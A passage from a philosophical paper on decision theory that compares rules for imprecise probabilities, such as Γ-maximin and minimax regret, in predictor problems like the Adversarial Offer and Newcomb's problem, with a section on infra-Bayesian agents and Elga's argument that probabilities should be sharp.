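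This gives the rule support that doesn't depend on predictors. But the theorem shows only that an agent with such preferences behaves as if she had some set of distributions. It doesn't show that the preferences are rational, or that her set must match her evidence. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that theories of ambiguity aversion haven't explained Ellsberg's choices as rational. He thinks a rational agent with imprecise beliefs should look for a robust choice, one that holds up reasonably well across the possibilities, instead of trying to avoid imprecision.

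Grünwald and Halpern justify the rule with a game. A bookie picks a distribution from the agent's set, and the agent picks an option without knowing which distribution he picked. When each plays a best reply to the other, the agent chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value. But they allow her to randomise, and the argument depends on this. If the buyer in the offer could toss a coin whose outcome the bookie couldn't foresee, her best strategy in the game would be to use it to choose between the boxes, which earns at least $0.50 on average. Without a coin, declining is not a best reply to any distribution the bookie might pick.

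Declining is right if the bookie picks his distribution after learning which option the agent has chosen. The seller is in a similar position, since he has usually predicted her choice correctly. An evidentialist would naturally take that as a reason to assume the worst about whichever box she buys. It is less clear that a causalist can do so, because she thinks the boxes' contents are fixed and unaffected by her choice.

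Grünwald and Halpern also reply to the complaint that the rule is too pessimistic. They say that it often recommends the same act as maximising expected value under a distribution that nobody would call pessimistic. That defence fails in the offer, where no distribution makes declining best. If declining is rational there, the reason can't just be that it maximises expected value under a sensible-looking distribution.

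Γ-maximin does better on another alleged counterexample to orthodox causal decision theory. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live without them, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he thinks that only a psychopath would press the button. If he starts out nearly certain that he isn't one, the orthodox theory can tell him to press it. Borchert observes that Γ-maximin can tell him not to, provided that his set contains distributions under which he is likely enough to be a psychopath. This gives a causalist some reason to take the rule seriously that doesn't depend on the Adversarial Offer, though the rule also has disadvantages in ordinary choices, which involve no predictor.

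### Weighting the best and worst cases

Someone who finds Γ-maximin too gloomy might pay some attention to the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule of this kind for choices without known probabilities. Let w be the weight the agent puts on the best case, between 0 and 1. Applied to a set of distributions, the rule values an option at

w × (highest expected value) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected value).

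With w = 0 this is Γ-maximin, and with w = 1 it is Γ-maximax, which Troffaes includes in his comparison and which looks only at the best case. In the offer, the value of a purchase with the wide set is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1,

so she buys once w exceeds ⅓. With the narrow set it is

1.625w − 0.25(1 − w) = 1.875w − 0.25,

and she buys once w exceeds about 0.13.

A buyer who puts a weight of 0.2 on the best case therefore declines if she knows nothing about the seller's accuracy. She buys when she learns that he predicts people correctly three times out of four, because this information raises the worst case by 75 cents and lowers the best case by only 37.5 cents. It should have made her less willing to buy. The rule protects only very cautious agents, and it doesn't specify how cautious an agent should be.

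### Minimising regret

Borchert mentions one more rule, adapted from an idea of Savage's, that could recommend the envelope in the Frustrater. Under a given distribution, an option's expected regret is how far its expected value falls below the highest available. Under minimax expected regret, the agent must choose the option whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest. The rule is appealing because the agent won't have fallen too far short of the best she could have done, whichever distribution is right. In the Frustrater, Borchert calculates a largest expected regret of $60 for the envelope and $100 for each box.

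Regret is always largest at a corner of each set, so we can apply the rule to the offer by checking only the corners. The corners of the wide set are the three distributions that assign probability 1 to one prediction. If the seller is certain to have predicted box 1, box 2 yields $2 and box 1 loses $1, so buying box 1 has a regret of $3. Declining has a regret of $2 whatever he predicted. The largest regret is $2 for declining and $3 for each purchase, so the rule requires her to decline.

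The corners of the narrow set are the three act-conditional distributions. If she will buy box 1, that box is worth −$0.25 and the other is worth $1.625, so her regret from buying box 1 is $1.875. The largest regret from declining is $1.625, so she declines again, but the margin has shrunk to 25 cents.

The seller can overcome it by changing what he does in two respects. He puts $5 in each box if he predicts that she will decline. And when he is wrong about someone who buys a box, it is always because he predicted the other box, never because he predicted that she would decline. The price is still $1, his accuracy is still 0.75, and his errors about people who decline are still evenly split. The payoffs are now:

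| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | +2 | +4 |
| Buy box 2 | +2 | −1 | +4 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the wide set, the largest regret from declining is $4, when he predicted that she would decline and she could have made $4 from either box. The largest regret from buying a box is still $3, so the rule now requires her to buy one.

The narrow set has new corners, because the seller's errors fall differently. At each corner the options have these causal values:

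| Supposing that she will | Value of box 1 | Value of box 2 | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | +$1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Decline | +$3.125 | +$3.125 | $0 |

The largest regret is $1.50 for each purchase and $3.125 for declining, so she buys with this set too. Her average result is 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 2 = −$0.25, the same loss as in the original offer.

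That loss depends on the change in the errors. If the seller's mistakes about purchasers were still evenly split, one purchaser in eight would find $5, and purchasers would break even on average. As it is, the seller never pays out the $5, because he never predicts that a purchaser will decline, and people who decline don't get a box. The $5 affects the buyer's choice only through the regret she might feel at missing it.

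With the narrow set, she buys even if the seller lowers the prize back to $3 and keeps only the new pattern of errors, because the largest regret is $1.50 for buying and $1.625 for declining. So the rule's good advice in the original offer depended on how we split the seller's errors, which his accuracy doesn't determine.

The seller could also offer a single box. Suppose he puts $3 in it if he predicts that she will decline and nothing if he predicts that she will buy, and is right three times out of four in each case. With the wide set, her largest regret is $1 if she buys and $2 if she declines. With the narrow set, the figures are $0.25 and $1.25. With either set, she buys and loses $0.25 on average. In the original offer, the second box protected her because she could regret not buying it when she bought the first.

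Nehring argues that a robust choice legitimately depends on the other available options, even when this violates standard consistency conditions. That may be right, because if the aim is to stay close to the best available option, it matters what is available. But this dependence also lets the seller change the buyer's choice by changing what he puts on sale.

The Frustrater can do something similar by putting $150 in each box whenever he expects the agent to take the envelope. The envelope's largest regret then rises to $110, while each box's stays at $100. An agent who minimises her largest regret over all distributions will therefore take a box, and an accurate Frustrater will usually have left it empty.

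### The same beliefs, different verdicts

In this table, figures in brackets are for the narrow set, and verdicts without figures are the same for both sets.

| Rule | Original offer | Offer with $5 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Buy either box | Buy either box |
| Maximality | Any option | Any option |
| Γ-maximin | Decline | Decline |
| Best-and-worst weighting | Buy if the weight on the best case is above 0.33 (0.13) | Buy if it is above 0.20 (0.07) |
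| Minimax expected regret | Decline | Buy either box |

Giving up the single distribution is therefore not enough to protect the buyer from losing money, because it doesn't settle whether she should buy a box. Two buyers with the same set of distributions can make opposite choices, and one can lose as much as the orthodox buyer does. Of these rules, only Γ-maximin forbids the purchase in both versions without further assumptions about the buyer's character. Her reasons for having imprecise beliefs don't justify following that rule, so she needs separate reasons for it.

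### When the distribution may vary with the option

So far, each distribution in the set has applied to all three options. *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* (Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, 2021) develops a more general model in which the states may depend on the act. Each option has an index that records the act it belongs to. The agent's set now contains vectors, which are ordered lists with one distribution for each index. To evaluate an option under a vector, she uses the distribution for that option's index. Under this model's version of E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it has the highest expected value under at least one vector in the set.

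For example, in the version of the car park extortion case that Blackwell takes from Joyce, protection costs $10 and a new windshield costs $400. Suppose every vector in the driver's set assigns a broken windshield a probability of at most 0.01 if she pays and at least 0.5 if she refuses. Her expected cost is then at most $14 if she pays and at least $200 if she refuses, so paying is the only acceptable option, even though neither probability is precise.

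Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu give a reason from causal modelling for using sets of distributions. Causal models normally assume that two things are independent once we take account of their causes. This assumption can fail if someone reads the model's probabilities as her own degrees of belief. Suppose she thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Her average probability of heads is 0.5, but her probability of two heads in a row is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, not 0.25. The tosses look dependent although neither influences the other. If she keeps the two distributions separate, the tosses are independent under each.

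They also prove that an agent's choices determine her set of vectors uniquely. For any vector, they construct a menu of one sure option and several gambles, all with the same expected value under that vector. Under any other vector, at least one gamble is better than the sure option. She therefore finds the sure option acceptable if and only if her set contains the original vector.

This model's verdict on the offer depends on which vectors the buyer admits. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu use the model for the probabilities that would result from intervening on an act. An intervention on today's choice would not change yesterday's prediction, so in each vector a causalist should use the same distribution for all three options. The model then gives the same verdict as ordinary E-admissibility, and the buyer has to buy a box.

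Suppose instead that she lets the distributions in a vector differ, drawing each freely from the narrow set. One vector then pairs box 1 with a probability of 0.75 that the seller predicted box 1, and box 2 with a probability of 0.75 that he predicted box 2. Under that vector each purchase is worth −$0.25, so declining is best and therefore acceptable. But in Newcomb's problem the same freedom allows a vector that pairs taking one box with a high probability of finding the million and taking both with a low one. Taking one box then becomes acceptable too, so the rule no longer respects causal dominance. A causalist who makes declining permissible this way must also explain why her beliefs about a fixed prediction should vary with what she chooses.

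### Two boxes under Γ-maximin

Γ-maximin needs no such freedom, and it keeps causal dominance. In Newcomb's problem, the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes doesn't depend on q, the probability that the million is there, so the lowest value of taking both is also $1,000 higher:

| Values of q in the set | Lowest value of one box | Lowest value of both |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 1 | $0 | $1,000 |
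| From 0.25 to 0.75, for a predictor with 75% accuracy | $250,000 | $251,000 |

The same reasoning works for any problem with finitely many states. If one option is better than another in every state, there is a smallest margin by which it is better, and its lowest expected value exceeds the other's by at least that margin.

Γ-maximin may not prefer an option that is better under every distribution in the set if the margin can be arbitrarily small. Schervish and colleagues return to their example with the sure payoff of 0.4, but let the probabilities for the first state range down to 0.4 without including it. The gamble on that state then has a higher expected value than the sure option under every distribution in the set. But that value can be arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Γ-maximin treats the two options as equal. Including 0.4 in the set removes the problem, and it can't arise in Newcomb's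 problem, where the margin is always $1,000.

The other four rules also select two-boxing. Taking one box isn't best under any distribution, taking both is better under all of them, the extra $1,000 raises both the best and worst cases, and it reduces regret by the same amount throughout the set. So a causalist can use any of these rules with a shared distribution without giving up causal dominance. But she has to accept the consequences of dominance, including that it costs her $35 on average against the Semi-Frustrater.

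## How far worst-case expected value protects the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a causalist could escape their argument with Γ-maximin. The buyer would consider several distributions, including one under which box 1 is probably empty and one under which box 2 is probably empty.

They also mention an objection based on the principle, held by some theorists, that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets. To a causalist the boxes are roughly such bets, since one is full whenever the other is empty. A buyer with a single distribution follows the principle and loses money. Seamus Bradley has argued that an agent with imprecise probabilities should not follow it. Even if he is right, such an agent can still accept one of the bets, because her choice under Γ-maximin depends on which distributions she includes.

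### How wide the set has to be

If a box holds $3 with probability f, buying it for $1 has a causal value of 3f − 1, which is negative when f is below ⅓. So a buyer using Γ-maximin refuses both boxes only if, for each box, some distribution in the set puts the probability that it holds money below ⅓. No single distribution can do this for both boxes, so the set needs at least two distributions that differ widely.

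| Chance that each box holds money | Lowest value of a purchase | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | +$0.50 | Buy |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +$0.20 | Buy |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | −$0.10 | Decline |
| 0.25 to 0.875 (mixtures of the act-conditional distributions) | −$0.25 | Decline |
| 0 to 1 (all distributions) | −$1.00 | Decline |

The buyer in the second row has imprecise beliefs and follows a cautious rule, and she still loses a quarter on average.

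The sets in the last two rows lead to the same choice when the seller is right 75% of the time, but they can lead to different choices when he is less accurate. If he is right 60% of the time, a purchased box is full 40% of the time, so people who buy gain 20 cents on average. With the mixtures, the lowest expected value of a purchase is also 20 cents, so the buyer buys. With all distributions, the lowest is still −$1, so she turns down a profitable deal. Γ-maximin with that set compares only the worst payoffs, so nothing she learns about the seller's accuracy can change her choice.

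Ignoring the seller's accuracy protects the buyer from being wrong about it. If she thinks he is right 60% of the time when he is really right 75% of the time, using the mixtures leads her to buy a box and lose money, whereas using the set of all distributions does not.

### What could justify that width

The mixtures are wide enough because they leave her own choice completely open. If q₁ is the probability that she will buy box 1, the probability that the seller predicted box 1 is 0.125 + 0.625q₁. This exceeds ⅔ only if q₁ is above 13/15, or about 0.87. So to be protected, she must leave open both that she is more than 87% likely to buy box 1 and that she is more than 87% likely to buy box 2.

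A little self-knowledge can rule out one of these. Suppose she knows that she tends to pick the first of two similar things, and puts her probability of buying box 1 at 0.5 or more. Then the probability that the seller predicted box 2 is at most 0.4375, and box 2 is worth at least $0.6875 under every remaining distribution, so she buys it. A seller with a copy of her program will have predicted this and probably left box 2 empty.

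Γ-maximin protects her even less if she is confident that she will decline. If every distribution in her set implies a probability above 2/15 (about 13%) that she will decline, she can't be 87% likely to buy either box, so under Γ-maximin she should buy one. If she is certain that she will decline, only one distribution remains, and the expected gain from buying either box is $1.625. So the rule protects her only if she doesn't infer anything about the boxes from her own intention to follow it.

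The argument from unspecific evidence doesn't resolve this difficulty, because a buyer who has made up her mind has quite specific evidence about what the seller predicted. It also doesn't cover the buyer who has seen the list of 10,000 earlier customers. The list gives her a single distribution, so she would make the same choice under Γ-maximin as under the orthodox theory.

Evidential autonomy, the principle that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, gives a better justification. A buyer who applies it to the boxes accepts the three act-conditional distributions but refuses to say how likely each is to be the relevant one, which leaves her with all of their mixtures. The principle also gives her a reason not to take probabilities from the list. Those probabilities depend on how often earlier customers made each choice, so adopting them would amount to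 forecasting her own choice from theirs.

This should trouble a causalist more than anyone. Once she has firmly decided to decline, she has good evidence that the seller filled both boxes yesterday. She must set that evidence aside, although the principle doesn't obviously cover beliefs about what another person has done.

### A guarantee against losing choices

If her set is wide enough, Γ-maximin protects her in many other problems too. The following proof is our own. Write V(A) for the evidential expectation of an option A, and L(A) for its lowest expected value over the set. V(A) is the expected value of A under its act-conditional distribution. If the set contains that distribution, the lowest value over the set can't be any higher:

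L(A) ≤ V(A).

Now add a sure option that pays s in every state. Its lowest expected value is s, so Γ-maximin chooses A only if L(A) is at least s. It follows that

V(A) ≥ L(A) ≥ s.

So if the set contains each option's act-conditional distribution, the rule never selects an option whose evidential expectation is below the sure payoff. When the buyer can decline at no cost, the rule never selects an option with a negative evidential expectation.

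The proof doesn't depend on the number of boxes, the prizes or how the seller's errors are distributed. The seller therefore can't escape the result by filling the boxes with $5 for people he expects to decline, which was enough to defeat minimax expected regret. The proof also requires only that the buyer include certain distributions in her set, not that she accept evidential expectations as the right guide to choice.

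However, the guarantee depends on how accurate her beliefs about the seller are. If her act-conditional probabilities are wrong, an option to which she assigns a positive evidential expectation can still lose money on average. The set of all distributions avoids this problem because it contains the correct act-conditional distributions, whatever they are.

### Coins

Suppose the buyer can choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin whose result the seller can't foresee. The first three columns below cover this case, with heads and tails averaged. The last column applies only if the seller also tries to predict whether she will toss the coin, and leaves both boxes empty when he expects her to.

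| | Predicted box 1 | Predicted box 2 | Predicted decline | Predicted toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Buy box 2 | +2 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Toss for it | +0.50 | +0.50 | +2 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the last column, the toss is worth at least $0.50 in every state, and so under every distribution. A buyer whose set is wide enough to make her refuse both boxes will therefore toss the coin and make money. An orthodox buyer is at best indifferent between the toss and the better box, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a small change can end this indifference. If box 1 always contains an extra cent, a buyer who thinks the two predictions equally likely will buy box 1, and the seller can foresee this. The Γ-maximin buyer still prefers the coin, which is now worth at least $0.505.

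If the seller empties both boxes when he predicts a toss, the buyer can lose a dollar whichever way she buys. Suppose that, whichever option she chooses, he is right 75% of the time and his errors are evenly split among the other three predictions. If she buys box 1, it is full only if he predicted box 2 or declining, which has a probability of 1/6. Buying box 1 and tossing therefore each have an evidential expectation of −$0.50. A buyer who follows Γ-maximin declines, whether she considers only the mixtures of the four act-conditional distributions or all distributions.

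An orthodox buyer might also decline here. The proof that she must buy relied on every state having at least one full box, and she may think that the seller probably expected her to toss a coin. But if she is certain that she will decline, she thinks each box is full with probability 5/6 and values it at $1.50, which gives her a reason to buy. Requiring a ratifiable option doesn't help her, because there isn't one. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could raise the prizes until a box looks attractive even to someone who suspects that both are empty. The guarantee still applies in that case, since it holds for any prizes.

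If the seller instead empties the boxes when he sees a toss, the toss itself causes the loss. Suppose he notices a toss with probability r. If he predicted that she would buy one of the boxes, tossing is worth

r × (−1) + (1 − r) × 0.50 = 0.50 − 1.50r.

A Γ-maximin buyer who uses all distributions keeps tossing a coin as long as r, the chance that the seller notices the toss, is below ⅓, and declines when it is higher. If the seller notices one toss in five, she still makes at least 20 cents on average. For an orthodox buyer, any chance of being noticed makes tossing strictly worse than buying the box she values more, so she goes back to buying that box predictably and losing money.

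Besides Oesterheld and Conitzer's, another argument against the orthodox theory involves a coin. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, discusses a version of Death in Damascus that Arif Ahmed published in 2014. A man can go to Aleppo, stay in Damascus, or pay a merchant a small fee to choose between the two by tossing a coin that even Death can't predict.

If his life is worth 10 units and x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, going to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), going to Damascus is worth 10x, and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. One of the cities is always worth at least 5, so the orthodox theory never recommends paying for the coin, however small the fee. Ahmed takes this to refute the theory.

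Γ-maximin can recommend the coin. If Death is right 90% of the time about people who choose a city themselves, x ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 across the act-conditional distributions. Each city then has a lowest expected value of 1, and the man should be willing to pay any fee below 4 for the coin. Borchert thinks his argument from unspecific evidence also applies to Ahmed's case, which would give the man a reason to use a wide set of probabilities.

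Lu defends the orthodox verdict by arguing that paying for the merchant's coin loses its appeal once we consider the possible explanations of how Death could foresee everything except that coin. That reply is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, where the seller's powers are easy to explain. A seller who runs a copy of the buyer's program can predict her deliberate choices without being able to predict a physical coin.

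### The Monday opt-out

Orthodox and E-admissible buyers pay $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale because they expect to buy a box if it goes ahead. A Γ-maximin buyer with a wide enough set expects to decline on Tuesday, so leaving the sale in place will cost her nothing and she doesn't pay.

The rule the buyer will follow on Tuesday matters more than the one she follows on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that even an evidential theorist would pay on Monday if she knew she would follow the orthodox theory on Tuesday. Schwarz likewise sees nothing wrong with paying if you know you are inclined to buy a box, though he thinks buying one would be stupid.

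Being cautious only on Monday can produce the sure loss. Suppose the buyer uses Γ-maximin on Monday but maximality on Tuesday. Maximality permits her to buy or decline, and she has no idea which she will do. The lowest expected value of leaving the sale in place is −$0.25, so she pays 20 cents to avoid the sale.

A buyer who uses Γ-maximin on both days has to change her beliefs between them. On Monday she relies on a forecast that she will decline on Tuesday. That forecast implies that both boxes are probably full, so if she still accepts it on Tuesday, she buys a box. Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction would let her drop the forecast when she makes Tuesday's choice.

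Oesterheld and Conitzer's complaint about the orthodox buyer applies here too. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can explain why she would commit to one box before the prediction but takes both afterwards, because in between she loses her influence over what is in the opaque box. The Γ-maximin buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, so her only explanation is that Tuesday's choice has become her present one. But her change of mind is less damaging than the orthodox buyer's, because it doesn't lead her to pay the fee or buy a box.

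### Selling a box that is probably full

A Γ-maximin agent is guaranteed to do no worse than the sure option, but not to do as well as she could. Suppose she already owns a box. A predictor put $3 in it if he expected her to keep it and nothing if he expected her to sell, and he is right 75% of the time about each choice. Someone offers her $0.80 for it.

| | Predicted keep | Predicted sell |
|---|---|---|
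| Keep the box | $3.00 | $0.00 |
| Sell the box | $0.80 | $0.80 |

The evidential expectation of keeping the box is 0.75 × $3 = $2.25. But across mixtures of the two act-conditional distributions, the probability that the box is full ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest expected value of keeping it is therefore $0.75, so she sells it for $0.80. People who keep their boxes are on average $1.45 richer than she is.

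An orthodox agent usually does better here. She keeps the box unless she thinks the chance that it is full is below 0.267, which would require her to be about 97% sure she was going to sell it. If she is confident that she will keep it, she values it at $2.25 and is content with her decision. Assuming the worst about whatever one chooses helps in the Adversarial Offer because the seller punishes people for making the choice he predicted. In this case the predictor rewards people who keep their boxes, and an agent who assumes the worst loses that reward.

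The agent could defend herself as Lewis defended two-boxers. Most people who sell have empty boxes, and the boxes they sell are worth only 75 cents on average, so she got five cents more than that. But causal dominance doesn't require selling here, whereas it did require taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She sells because of her decision rule, and causalists who follow a different rule end up with $2.25 on average.

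If she uses the mixtures, nobody can make money on average by buying her box, since she won't sell it for less than 75 cents. If she uses all distributions, which protected her against mistakes about the seller's accuracy, the lowest expected value of keeping the box is zero, so she would sell it for 10 cents. Another trader could then exploit her by buying the box, gaining 65 cents on average.

The rule does no better with Borchert's friendly predictor. If he never errs, the mixtures include every distribution, and since each box is empty in one of the two states, each has a lowest expected value of $0. Γ-maximin therefore ranks the two boxes equally, although everyone who takes the black box gets $100 and everyone who takes the silver box gets $10. If we add an envelope containing $1, the rule requires the buyer to take the envelope.

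### Infra-Bayesian treatments of predictors

Sets of distributions and worst-case choice are also central to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020. They designed it for agents that can't form a complete model of their environment, for instance because other agents in it can predict them. Its proponents recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so a causalist can't adopt it as a modern form of Γ-maximin.

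Unlike Γ-maximin, the models allow each option its own set of distributions. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. The problem is equivalent to a game in which, each round, the agent picks an arm and an adversary then chooses a distribution from that arm's set. The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward over its set. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, use the same framework and give a fast learning method for one class of these problems.

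Neither work applies the framework to Newcomb's problem, but we can do so by giving each option a set that contains only its act-conditional distribution. Each option's value is then its evidential expectation, so with a predictor who is right 75% of the time, the agent takes one box and declines the Adversarial Offer.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) and tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1. The agent chooses a policy, a probability of taking one box, and its set of distributions may depend on that policy. It takes one box when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55 and both when the accuracy is below 0.55. At an accuracy of α, the expected payoff is 10α for one box and 11 − 10α for both, so evidential decision theory switches at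 the same point.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent makes the right choice for the right reason, while evidential decision theory gets the causal structure wrong. The experiment gives little support to that contrast. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to be cautious about, and its choice is due entirely to the environment's dependence on its policy. The program also passes the chosen policy to the environment, where the predictor reads it. The policy therefore influences the prediction, so a causalist choosing a policy would also take one box, and she disagrees only about a choice made after the prediction.

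Under the same model, the buyer's best policy in the Adversarial Offer would depend on whether the seller can foresee how her randomising device will turn out. If he can read her policy but not foresee the outcome, she does best to buy each box with a probability of about 0.43 and otherwise decline. This earns about 70 cents on average, slightly more than choosing a box by a fair coin toss, because occasional refusals sometimes lead the seller to fill both boxes. If he can foresee the outcome, as in the original offer, she does best to decline.

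*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches one-boxing from complete uncertainty about what a perfect predictor expected, much like the set of all distributions. Γ-maximin would take both boxes given that set, but the post treats any act that contradicts the prediction as logically impossible. It evaluates a policy by its largest expected loss, and impossible cases add no loss, so they can never be the worst case. Taking one box is then worth a million dollars, and taking both is worth a thousand. Against a perfect seller, the same treatment makes each purchase worth −$1, so the buyer declines.

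A causalist can't accept this step. Her argument for taking both boxes compares what she would get from each act while holding the prediction fixed, and the model removes the cases she needs for the comparison.

The post's method finds the best policy only if the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. The condition fails when a worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that the worse policy never reaches. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one of them only if he expects the agent to take just that box when she sees it full. An agent who would take both never sees the box full, so the method gives her no reason to change what she would do if she saw it full. The Adversarial Offer satisfies the condition because the buyer makes a single choice, so any two policies differ in what she actually does.

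A causalist could still use the bandit models and require all the options to share one set. She would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But a learning agent in these models records the outcome each time it chooses an option. After many rounds with the seller, it would find that the boxes it bought held money about a quarter of the time. The causalist would have to keep that record from lowering the value of buying relative to declining, even though it is her best evidence of what buying a box will earn her.

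## What caution costs when nobody is predicting

A buyer who adopts Γ-maximin to protect herself from a predictor must also follow it when nobody has predicted anything. Suppose two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Exactly one box holds $3. She has no idea how the money got there, but she is sure that it didn't depend on any prediction of her choice.

Let f be the probability that the money is in box 1. Buying box 1 is worth 3f − 1 dollars, and buying box 2 is worth 3(1 − f) − 1, or 2 − 3f. These values sum to $1, so one of the purchases is always worth at least $0.50, the same minimum as in the Adversarial Offer. Here, though, buying a box is no evidence that it is empty, so an evidential theorist with a precise value for f buys one too.

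A Γ-maximin buyer who considers all distributions declines to buy a box. For each box, some distribution makes it certain that the box is empty, so the lowest expected value of buying it is −$1.

It is not obvious how much this costs the Γ-maximin buyer. The fifty cents is only a precise buyer's estimate, and a precise buyer who is 90% sure of the wrong box pays a dollar for nothing. But buyers who split evenly between the boxes gain an average of fifty cents each wherever the money is, while Γ-maximin buyers gain nothing.

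She could also let a fair coin choose the box. This has an expected value of fifty cents under every distribution, so Γ-maximin prefers it to declining. But it works only if the toss is binding. If the coin picks box 1 and she can still back out, she will decline, because the lowest expected value of buying box 1 is again −$1.

### Buying both boxes

Suppose instead that the shopkeeper offers her box 1 and then box 2, and she may buy both. Together, the boxes cost $2 and contain $3.

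| | Buys box 2 | Refuses box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought box 1 | +$1 for certain | −$1 or +$2 |
| Refused box 1 | −$1 or +$2 | $0 |

If she looks at each offer alone, she refuses box 1 because its lowest value is −$1, and then refuses box 2 for the same reason. She ends up with nothing when she could have had a dollar for certain.

If she looks ahead, she starts from the second offer. Once she owns box 1, buying box 2 guarantees her a dollar and refusing it might lose her a dollar, so she will buy it. If she has refused box 1, she will refuse box 2 too. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between a sure dollar and nothing, so she buys both boxes. The seller in the Adversarial Offer has to limit people to one box because anyone who bought both of his boxes would make at least a dollar.

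In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a pair of bets like these to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. The first bet loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. The agent cares only about money, knows in advance that she will get both offers, and will not change her mind about the weather between them.

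Elga's premise is that she must take at least one of the two bets. A precise agent always will, because the first bet is attractive when her probability of rain is below 60% and the second when it is above 40%. Elga does not claim that she must take both, since someone nearly certain of rain does better with the second alone.

Elga then argues that no good rule for imprecise probabilities delivers this result. Suppose the agent's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. A permissive rule lets her refuse each bet, and so both. A strict rule might require her to bet as if her probability were 45%, the midpoint of her range. But then she must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga sees no reason why evidence too unspecific to support a probability of 45% should support a price of $45.

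Other rules try to make her second choice fit her first. Under one, acting narrows an agent's beliefs, so refusing the first bet leaves her with a range of 60% to 80% and she takes the second. Elga objects that the same rule would make a woman confident of rain because she had put on a rain poncho, although her clothes are no evidence about the weather. The agent offered the bets could instead keep her beliefs and commit to a plan, or accept a ban on irrational sequences of acts. Elga replies by comparing a woman who has refused the first bet with one who was never offered it. The second bet has the same consequences for both, and they care about nothing else, so he thinks rationality cannot require only one of them to take it.

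Elga had listed Γ-maximin among the rules that can permit refusing both bets. He withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld and a paper by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He now accepts that an agent who has a wide enough set of probabilities and foresees the second bet will take both bets, as the buyer of the two boxes does.

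Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that a Γ-maximin agent with foresight never refuses both bets, whatever her set of probabilities. The same proof works for the boxes. Let *a* be the lowest probability in her set that box 2 holds the money.

- If a is above ⅓, box 2 on its own has a lowest value of 3a − 1, which is positive. So if she refuses box 1, she will buy box 2.
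- If a is ⅓ or less, refusing box 1 has a lowest value of at most zero, whatever she does next. Buying it has a lowest value of at least $1, because she can add box 2. So she buys box 1.

She has to know her own beliefs, expect them to stay the same, remember what she did, and be certain that she will choose rationally at the second offer. Chandler thinks Elga gives no reason to demand that an agent take one of the bets when these conditions fail. Causal dominance doesn't provide a reason, because she never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither, even though taking both is better in every state. Elga says he has no further argument for his premise and can only ask readers to picture someone who refuses both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that his assumptions are too strong, and that people with imprecise probabilities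 can make reasonable sequences of choices without them.

Chandler shows that E-admissibility and maximality can permit an agent to refuse both bets even when she has foresight and meets all his conditions. Suppose she thinks she is 50% likely to buy box 2, whether or not she buys box 1. Under the distribution that puts the money in box 2, buying box 1 is worth 0.5 × $1 + 0.5 × (−$1) = $0, and refusing it is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1. She may therefore refuse box 1. When she is offered box 2, she may refuse that too, because refusing is best under the distribution that puts the money in box 1.

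Γ-maximin requires a good deal of foresight, however. If the second offer will come with probability g, the lowest expected value of buying box 1 is g × $1 − (1 − g) × $1, or 2g − 1 dollars. A buyer who considers all distributions therefore refuses unless she thinks the second offer more likely than not. If it then comes as a surprise, she refuses that too. Elga's premise doesn't cover surprises, but the buyer has still missed a sure dollar.

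### Complementary bets when only one is available

When she may buy only one box, she cannot combine the two into a sure gain, and neither purchase is better than declining in every state. To fault her for declining, a critic needs the principle that she must accept one of two complementary bets even if she can't have both, which Seamus Bradley rejected in 2012.

Others had rejected it before him. Levi, whom Elga quotes, held that nobody is obliged to judge two such bets by the same probability distribution. Seidenfeld recalled hearing that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at odds of one to two, and Seidenfeld answered that "cowards may be rational". Buying a box carries the same odds, since the buyer risks one dollar to win two.

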